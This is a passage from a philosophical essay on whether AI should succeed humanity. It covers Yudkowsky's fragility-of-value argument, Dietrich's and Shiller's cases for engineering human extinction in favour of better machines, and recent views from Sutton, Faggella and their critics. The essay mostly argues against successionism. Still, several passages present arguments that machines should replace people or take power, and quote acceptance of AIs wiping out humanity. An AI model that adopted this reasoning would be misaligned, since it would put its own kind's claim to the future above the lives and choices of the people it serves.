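Yudkowsky later compared getting a machine's values 90% right to dialling nine of the ten digits of his telephone number correctly, which does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to him.

The comparison is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the parts of human value simply add up. Suppose there are ten parts, and a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each. A future that scores 0 on one part and 1 on the rest has a value of 0.9 if value is the average of the scores, but 0 if it is their product. Consciousness seems to work more like a factor in a product, since for many people nothing else is worth much without it. Humour is a harder case, because a kind and curious civilisation that never laughed would be missing something, but few people would call it worthless.

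The telephone comparison is less apt when the machine has every value but gets each slightly wrong. A number that is off by one in its last digit is no closer to reaching Yudkowsky than any other wrong number, but values can be partly satisfied. If all ten parts are 90% satisfied, the product is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, which is a grave loss but far from nothing. The stranger who answers the telephone is also a human being, who is conscious, gets bored and probably has some sympathy for the caller. The call may therefore quite satisfy someone who only wanted somebody to talk to, though it fails someone who needed Yudkowsky in particular.

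Yudkowsky's essay is more careful than the comparison. He wrote that more than one "single blow" could destroy all value, but not every one would, so it matters which parts of our values are essential. In *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky 2009), he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would do the most damage, though he called making any such list a fool's errand.

Another objection is that people do not usually fear small differences in values. Most of us have friends whose values differ slightly from ours, and we might be fairly happy for such a friend to become very powerful. Whether this applies to machines depends on what counts as a small difference. Suppose that the value of the future is the square root of the product of the amounts of two things, say happiness and knowledge. A machine with one unit of resources does best by putting half into each, which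 gives a value of 0.5. If it cares only about knowledge, it puts nothing into happiness, and the value is zero. If it puts 90% into knowledge and 10% into happiness, the value is 0.3, or 60% of the best possible. A friend with slightly different values is like this last machine, which neglects happiness but still gives it some resources.

On this reckoning, even a machine that cared about us a little might preserve a good deal. Yudkowsky replied, in the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless, that designers who wanted a machine to care slightly would face the same problem as designers who wanted it to care completely. He compared this with writing Windows 11, where the programmers would still have to write all the software. In his view, the difficulty is pointing the machine at the right goal, which is no easier when that goal gets a tenth of the resources than when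 it gets all of them. If he is right, partial success of this kind would be valuable, but designers who fail at full success are unlikely to achieve it.

### Who could be an heir

Yudkowsky still had no wish to keep the future human. In *Value is Fragile* he wrote that he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings who looked nothing like him, pursued pleasures he could not share and lived lives he could never understand, and he thought the future would look like this if things went right. People who would rather "let the Future go its own way" also hope for such a galaxy, but he argued that letting go would not produce it, because the wish for variety and wonder is itself a human value, and a machine without that value would not create them by accident.

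So Yudkowsky could welcome ending C, provided that the machines had the right values and kept them. He would have regarded D and E as almost total losses, whoever built the machines and however much human science they used. Moravec had expected robots to pick up human values from the people who made and taught them. Yudkowsky agreed that the values mattered, but thought a machine would have them only if its designers knew how to put them there. In his view, a successor had to inherit a way of judging what is worth doing, and a machine chosen without care would not have inherited it.

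The word "inheritance" may be too strong. Yudkowsky wrote in *In Praise of Boredom* that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had independently evolved sympathy, boredom and consciousness. Such aliens would have inherited nothing from us, yet their future would presumably be worth something. When readers pressed him on how likely this was, he said that evolved aliens would very probably have something like pleasure and pain and might well desire novelty, but that a paperclip maximiser was unlikely to. His argument is therefore much more about artificial minds, whose goals could be almost anything, than about where a successor comes from. This counts against Bostrom's term "Earth-originating", which would exclude the friendly aliens and include the paperclip maximiser.

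### Whether intelligent minds would converge

Yudkowsky's 1990s view still has defenders. The encyclopedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* reports that some philosophers expect any truly rational agent to be benevolent, so deliberate safeguards could be unnecessary or even harmful. They reason, roughly, that AI researchers are trying to build machines that respond to good arguments, that there are good arguments for being moral, and that a sufficiently rational machine will find them.

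Many philosophers would grant the second step, but the third is harder to defend because of the distinction Bostrom drew in 1998. A machine might follow the argument perfectly, agree that humans would call its plan wrong, and carry on. Ruling this out requires showing that failing to be moved by moral reasons is a defect in reasoning, like failing to see that a proof is valid. Some philosophers believe it is, but others have long disagreed. Anyone who relied on this view when building a superintelligence would be risking everyone's life on it, with no chance to try again if it were wrong.

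Hanson, who had read Yudkowsky's posts as they appeared, rejected the conclusion of *Value is Fragile*. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because we judge it by the values it gave us. This answer is consistent, but it means a paperclip maximiser could say the same of its own origins. His case for human values is that they are ours, and that we have no other standard for calling a future good. That will satisfy most people who are deciding what to build, but not someone who, like the younger Yudkowsky, wants a standard that doesn't depend on human values.

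### Whose values, and how settled they are

If designers must specify human values, they need to know what those values are. People disagree about values, and most have changed their minds about something important. Many people a few centuries ago approved of slavery, and a machine that preserved their values would have been a disaster. Even a machine with recognisably human values might therefore create a future that horrifies many people.

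Yudkowsky included metamorals in his formula partly for this reason, since a successor that inherits our ways of correcting ourselves need not keep our present mistakes. In 2004 he had proposed that a machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to being who they wished to be. It would act only where those wishes agreed. This avoids writing a final list of values, but nobody knows how much those wishes would agree, because two people who reason carefully from different starting points may end up disagreeing more than they did at first.

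The philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues address this uncertainty in the *Better Futures* essays, published in 2025 at the research organisation Forethought. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even a free, rich and peaceful society could lose most of its potential value through a single moral error, such as mistreating digital minds. They treat the future's value as something like many factors multiplied together, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of fragility. Yudkowsky was warning about machines with the wrong goals, but their argument also applies if humans stay in charge.

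*Convergence and Compromise* expresses doubt that most people would come to agree on what is best and also be motivated to pursue it. It places more hope in bargaining. For example, people who want the Earth left alone and people who want to fill distant galaxies with happy minds could each get most of what they want. Under such a bargain, nobody would have to settle human values before building a successor, and a group with the right values might achieve a great deal with only a small share of the power. This hope depends on nobody getting their way by threats and on some supporters of the right values having something to trade. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a secure ruler who learns what is valuable and does not care, which is a human case of what Bostrom had warned the young Yudkowsky about.

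These arguments change the comparison between humans and their successors, because H, the value of the lost human future in the sum G + (H − S), may be far below the best possible. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and its future would then achieve only 10% of what it could, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise this to 10%, while making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 80%. On these figures, a machine civilisation that achieved 15% of the best possible future would be better than the human one it replaced, leaving aside G, the harm done in replacing it.

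## Dietrich's objection to listing AI among the ends of humanity

If a machine civilisation could be better than ours, people might have a reason to build one and make way for it. Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, drew this conclusion after the History Channel named artificial intelligence as one of seven possible causes of the end of human life. In *After The Humans Are Gone*, Dietrich (2007) agreed that machines might succeed us but thought worrying about it was a mistake. He argued that the best outcome for humans and the rest of life on Earth would be for us to develop intelligent machines and then bring about our own extinction.

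The programme's entry for AI presumably referred to hostile machines, like the one in ending E. Dietrich proposed a version of ending C, in which humanity ends and conscious machines continue. A catalogue could therefore keep its entry for AI without counting his proposal as a disaster.

### Human wrongdoing and its source

Dietrich began by arguing that humans are destroying other species. He expected humanity to die out eventually too, since 99.9% of all plant and animal species already have. He cited biologists who thought that up to 20% of living species could disappear within 30 years, and E. O. Wilson's estimate that half would be gone in a century at the current rate. "So, humans are asteroids," he concluded. Like Asimov's complaint about how we treat the Earth, this argument gives a reason for humanity to disappear but doesn't explain why machines should replace it.

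People also treat one another badly, and Dietrich traced much of this to evolution. His first example was child abuse. According to research he cited, having a stepfather is the best predictor that a child will be abused or killed. Among langurs, a kind of monkey, a male who takes over a troop kills the infants his predecessor fathered and then mates with their mothers. Dietrich thought that humans had inherited the same tendency. He also attributed rape to evolution, arguing that it occurs in every society and in many other animals, and that most victims are of childbearing age. He had extended the argument to sexism and racism in a 2001 article. He inferred that moral education would either fail or require draconian measures.

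This inference is weak, because an inherited tendency can still respond to upbringing, law and circumstances. Murder rates differ more than tenfold between countries, although the people in them share nearly all their evolutionary history. A trait can also strongly predict a crime that few people with the trait commit. Suppose that stepfathers kill 1 in 2,000 of the children they live with and genetic fathers kill 1 in 100,000. Living with a stepfather would multiply the risk by 50, yet 1,999 of every 2,000 children with stepfathers would not be killed by them. Many researchers also reject the evolutionary account of rape, which Dietrich presented as settled.

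Dietrich thought that art and science, among other things, were worth preserving, so he did not want humanity simply to vanish. He wrote that they used to justify our continued existence, but no longer would if machines could carry them on. He believed machines could do this because he accepted computationalism, the theory that the mind works by running algorithms. In his view, once researchers knew which algorithms, they could leave out at least some of the parts that make people behave abominably. They could also build in our best moral theories, which apply to all beings alike, so that the machines would not discriminate against anyone. After building such machines, he concluded, we should "exit, stage left".

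The good and bad parts of human nature may be hard to separate. The attachment that leads parents to give up years of their lives for their own children may also lead some of them to neglect other people's children. The engineers would also be human, and so, in Dietrich's view, would share the moral corruption that "infests our being". If Yudkowsky was right about how fragile value is, the engineers could ruin the result by leaving out one essential thing.

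### From better behaviour to our absence

Suppose the engineers succeed and the machines behave much better than we do. People don't normally think that good behaviour entitles anyone to take somebody else's place. If a family who never lied or stole moved in next door, their neighbours would have no duty to die childless and leave the family their homes.

Most of the wrongs on Dietrich's list have human victims, and the reason to prevent them is that they hurt those victims. Human extinction would end child abuse only because there would be no children left. His argument from the harm we do to other species is stronger, since those species would benefit from our absence. But once the machines existed, they could help protect forests and animals while people were still here. Dietrich needed to show that the harm people would still do despite this protection outweighs everything good in their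 lives, and he did not attempt the comparison.

His own moral theory also counts against the last step. He thought invidious distinctions between groups were central to immorality, and he wanted machines that viewed themselves and all other life on Earth with equal favour. Such a machine would have no reason to prefer its own kind to ours. It might also object to removing a whole species, including newborns, because of the way many of its members behave.

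In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating such offspring could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. This reason doesn't require humanity to disappear, and someone who accepts it can still have human children.

### Whether good machines would feel wonder

Dietrich replied at length to only one objection, which he called Weinberg's Problem after the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written, "The more the universe seems comprehensible, the more it also seems pointless." According to the objection, people came to science through awe and mystery, but the machines would be given a finished scientific worldview. They would never have believed that thunder was Thor's hammer. Though capable of wonder, they might never feel it, and so might create no art and no profound science. They would spend their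 time being good and looking after the planet.

Dietrich argued that philosophy would give the machines a sense of wonder, rather than answering that the Earth needs only good stewards. They would be conscious and unable to explain why, and they would not know whether the morality of an act depends on its results or on the act itself. Aristotle's biology is obsolete, but philosophers still argue with him as if he were a contemporary, and Dietrich thought the machines would be astonished that such problems never go away.

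Some machines might puzzle over consciousness, but others might decide that a question nobody has answered in 2,500 years is not worth asking. It is also not obvious that such puzzling would lead a machine to write music. Dietrich's reply made his proposal depend on the machines being conscious and capable of awe, as well as behaving well. The unfeeling machines of ending D would not meet these conditions, however well they treated the animals.

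### Shiller's argument from better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) reached a similar conclusion based on how well the successors would live, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. People age, fall ill, want things they cannot have and act against their own interests, because evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy. Shiller assumed that we will be able to build artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, and that leaving out our vices will be comparatively easy.

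He added to these assumptions the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we should make future lives much better whenever this would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if our choice changes who will exist. Large policies do change who will exist. A decision about fossil fuels affects who meets whom and when they have children, so in time it leads to an entirely different set of people. Those who live in the hotter world would never have been born without the policy that heated it, so the policy has not made them worse off. Most of us still think it wrong to ruin the climate for our own gain.

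Shiller argued that anyone who accepts this ban on lowering future well-being should also accept a call to raise it. Since neither choice makes any particular future person worse off, the ban can only mean that we should not choose a future with less well-being over one with more. It would then make no difference whether the beings who benefit are human. Artificial creatures could get better lives out of the same land, energy and raw materials. He concluded that once we can build such creatures, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and give them the resources.

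Dietrich's case would be much weaker if people behaved better, but Shiller's would not, because even good people grow old. The two also disagreed about animals. Dietrich wanted machines that would let the rest of the world live in peace. Shiller suggested in a footnote that it was about as plausible that we should also eradicate all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer greatly and artificial creatures could make better use of the space.

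Dietrich considered several objections. One was that struggle and imperfection may give life its depth. He answered that designers could build in whatever imperfections were good for a creature, and that evolution is unlikely to have given us exactly the right amount of misery. Another was that medicine might perfect people instead. He thought it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair a body not designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a great deal of farmland. He granted that something would be lost if identical creatures filled the Earth, but argued that artificial creatures could be more varied than people. If there is value in preserving a species, he thought a token number of humans in small communities would be enough.

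This last concession means that his argument from resources supports a much smaller human population but gives very little reason for extinction. One route he suggested was a gradual decline, with each generation significantly smaller than the one before. If each were half the size of the last, 8 billion people would become about 60 million after seven generations, or roughly two centuries. If resource use fell in proportion, over 99% of what people now use would already be available to the machines. It would take another 26 generations to reach the last human, and that would free less than 1% more.

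Shiller acknowledged that readers might take his argument as a reductio, in which an unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one assumption is false. He suggested that sceptics could deny that we will ever create artificial minds, that we will ever know we have created them, that anything can replace our value, or that we owe much to future generations.

### Killing, consent and the people now alive

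Shiller ruled out force and suicide. Dietrich did not explain how humans were to go extinct, though he hoped they could do so with some dignity. The wrongness of killing is a decisive objection to ending E and to any plan to hasten human extinction, but it does not apply if people freely decide to have no children. On the view Torres calls equivalence, extinction of that kind need not be bad, but nobody would have a duty to bring it about for the sake of beings who do not yet exist.

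Living people could still lose a great deal, because for many of them having children and grandchildren is a main purpose of life. Shiller thought the last generation need not despair, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. His principle also applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small. This protects people less than it seems to, because the sacrifice only has to be small relative to the gain. If quadrillions of happy machines might follow, almost any sacrifice by 8 billion people would qualify.

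Shiller's better safeguard is consent. He did not want to stop anybody from having natural children, and he left open whether replacement is a duty or only "the good and decent thing" to do. But extinction by consent would require almost everyone in every generation to agree. If 1% of people refused and had enough children to replace themselves, about 80 million humans would remain, more than enough to continue the species. Anyone who thinks extinction is the right goal but that nobody may impose it should expect never to achieve it.

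### Partiality towards one's own kind

Shiller compared attachment to the human species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Nina Panickssery defends the attachment in *Why I am not a successionist*. She contrasts our evolution from apes with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas may be admirable, but the chimps have no descendants. Panickssery would rather our actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and with less total well-being than machines would.

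People can favor their own without prejudice. Hardly anyone condemns parents for spending their savings on their own child when the money would do more good for a stranger's, and those parents need not believe that their child matters more from everybody's point of view. Similarly, people who want human grandchildren can admit that a machine's happiness matters as much as a human's. Such partiality is enough to justify refusing to make way for conscious machines, though it would not excuse cruelty to them.

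An argument from attachment to humanity will not persuade people who don't feel that attachment. *Alignment and succession*, a 2026 essay from the blog No Set Gauge, argues that you and your lineage have a right to go on living and holding power even if somebody has "proved" that something else would be better. One reader replied that they felt no more attachment to humans 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of machines, since neither would share their present values. Another asked why AI systems should not claim the whole universe on the same grounds. The second objection is easier to answer, because a right to keep your own place does not include a right to take everyone else's.

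### Doubtful successors as a last resort

Dietrich and Shiller both assumed that the machines would be conscious. Shiller called it very reasonable to doubt this, and especially to doubt that we could ever know, but added that such doubt does not change the moral question. It still matters to the decision because, as with the experts whom Leslie criticised, if they were wrong about consciousness, nobody would be left to benefit from humanity's departure.

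Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, plan for machines that probably feel nothing. They think humanity has intrinsic value and that we should preserve it. If conscious life exists only on Earth, its end might be the end of all value in the universe. But they think that if irreversible climate change or an incurable virus were about to drive us extinct, we should build successors to save part of what we would lose.

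Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her seriously ill daughter. Humanoid robots might similarly study particular people and reproduce their voices, knowledge, tastes and affections. Even without feelings, such robots could behave morally and add to knowledge. They might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us, so even someone who values only conscious lives has a reason to prefer ending D to an asteroid, provided that the robots are willing and able to do this. Lavazza and Vilaça would still prefer humanity's survival to either outcome.

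Somebody would have to decide which people to copy and which traits to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça point out that a population of kind, submissive robots might not make the best society, because assertiveness is sometimes useful. They doubt that assemblies or votes could settle such questions in time, and suggest that a machine-learning algorithm should choose. They accept that such systems can inherit biases from their data and designers, but hope that the best experts could reduce them. The proposal mostly shifts the disagreement to what counts as a flourishing society, because someone must first define that for the algorithm.

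### Defenders and critics in 2025 and 2026

Critics now call the belief that machines should succeed humanity "successionism". *Alignment and succession* distinguishes two forms of it. In the first, machines decide the future, though people may still be around. In the second, machines are the only beings left whose experiences matter. Dietrich and Shiller defended the second, but some of the best-known recent statements concern only the first.

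Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the Turing Award in 2025. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he gave four reasons why he thinks succession is inevitable: nobody can decide on behalf of all humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. Sutton was predicting who will hold power, and he said the successors might be augmented humans, so biological humans need not die out even if he is right.

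Patel accepted all four steps without concluding that people should welcome the result. Sutton had said we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and be proud of them. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that we would be quite concerned about handing power to a future generation of Nazis. The same reply works against Moravec's argument from descent. Patel wanted to give AIs good values, as parents do with children. When Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on, Patel said there probably weren't, but that parents teach their children honesty anyway.

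In the abstract of his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, Sutton goes beyond prediction and recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". David Price, whose 2025 Wall Street Journal essay calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there is nothing sacred about human DNA, and that if we really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". His acceptance is conditional, but the condition leaves out what the people who died would have wanted. He had told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and it is hard to see how he could hold both views.

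Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is a clearer case of someone who welcomes succession. According to the Journal essay, the book *Life 3.0* describes Page arguing that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that the few people who believe AI should supplant us hold positions of great influence.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella organises symposiums on what he calls a "worthy successor". Wired's report *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World* (2025) describes one in a mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Faggella thinks that people who build advanced AI should aim for a mind so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide what becomes of life. Most machines anybody could build would fail this condition, and it does not specify that humans must disappear. Joe Carlsmith,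 a guest on Faggella's podcast, gave the idea a milder reading, in which the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI.

The word "you" in Faggella's definition creates a difficulty, because people may not agree about what they would gladly prefer. Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* reports that Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told a second symposium, in New York in September 2025, that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. If Faggella was right, a successor that the people in that room preferred might take power over many others who had not chosen it.

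The blogger Scott Alexander is more cautious. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he discusses what AIs would need before he could accept them as successors, including consciousness and separate individuals instead of a hive mind. He also asks whether they would have art and philosophy. A machine that only wanted paperclips would still study physics, but it might have no use for music. Panickssery would try to build a worthy successor only if human extinction were nearly inevitable anyway. She would not choose one over a human future on the grounds that it was better.

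*Alignment and succession* argues against the idea that we can name what makes a successor better and then ask for more of it. Some people in the technology industry say they value complexity. But one standard mathematical measure of complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces something, and by that measure a string of random digits is as complex as a string can be. Faggella calls what he values "potentia", his own word. The essay treats this as a way of avoiding the problem, though one of its readers understood him to mean the growth of life in a form that respects individuals.

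The essay also imagines a man who wants to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones because the result would be greener and have more birds. A reader objected that a better forest would obviously not be plastic. It might have trees the size of redwoods, walkways between them, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The objection is fair because improvement is possible, and the essay's example makes it look absurd. But the reader judged the new forest by what people enjoy about forests, and would not have wanted it to replace every forest on Earth. Someone could likewise be delighted that machines exist without wanting them to replace us.

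In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tries to explain why such views attract people who build AI. He argues that working on a technology that might end humanity creates a painful tension, so ideas that relieve it tend to spread. Successionism relieves it by casting the builders as heroes on the right side of history. This may well be true, but it does not show that successionism is false. A successionist could reply that evolution gave people a strong attachment to their own descendants, which would explain equally well why most people reject successionism.
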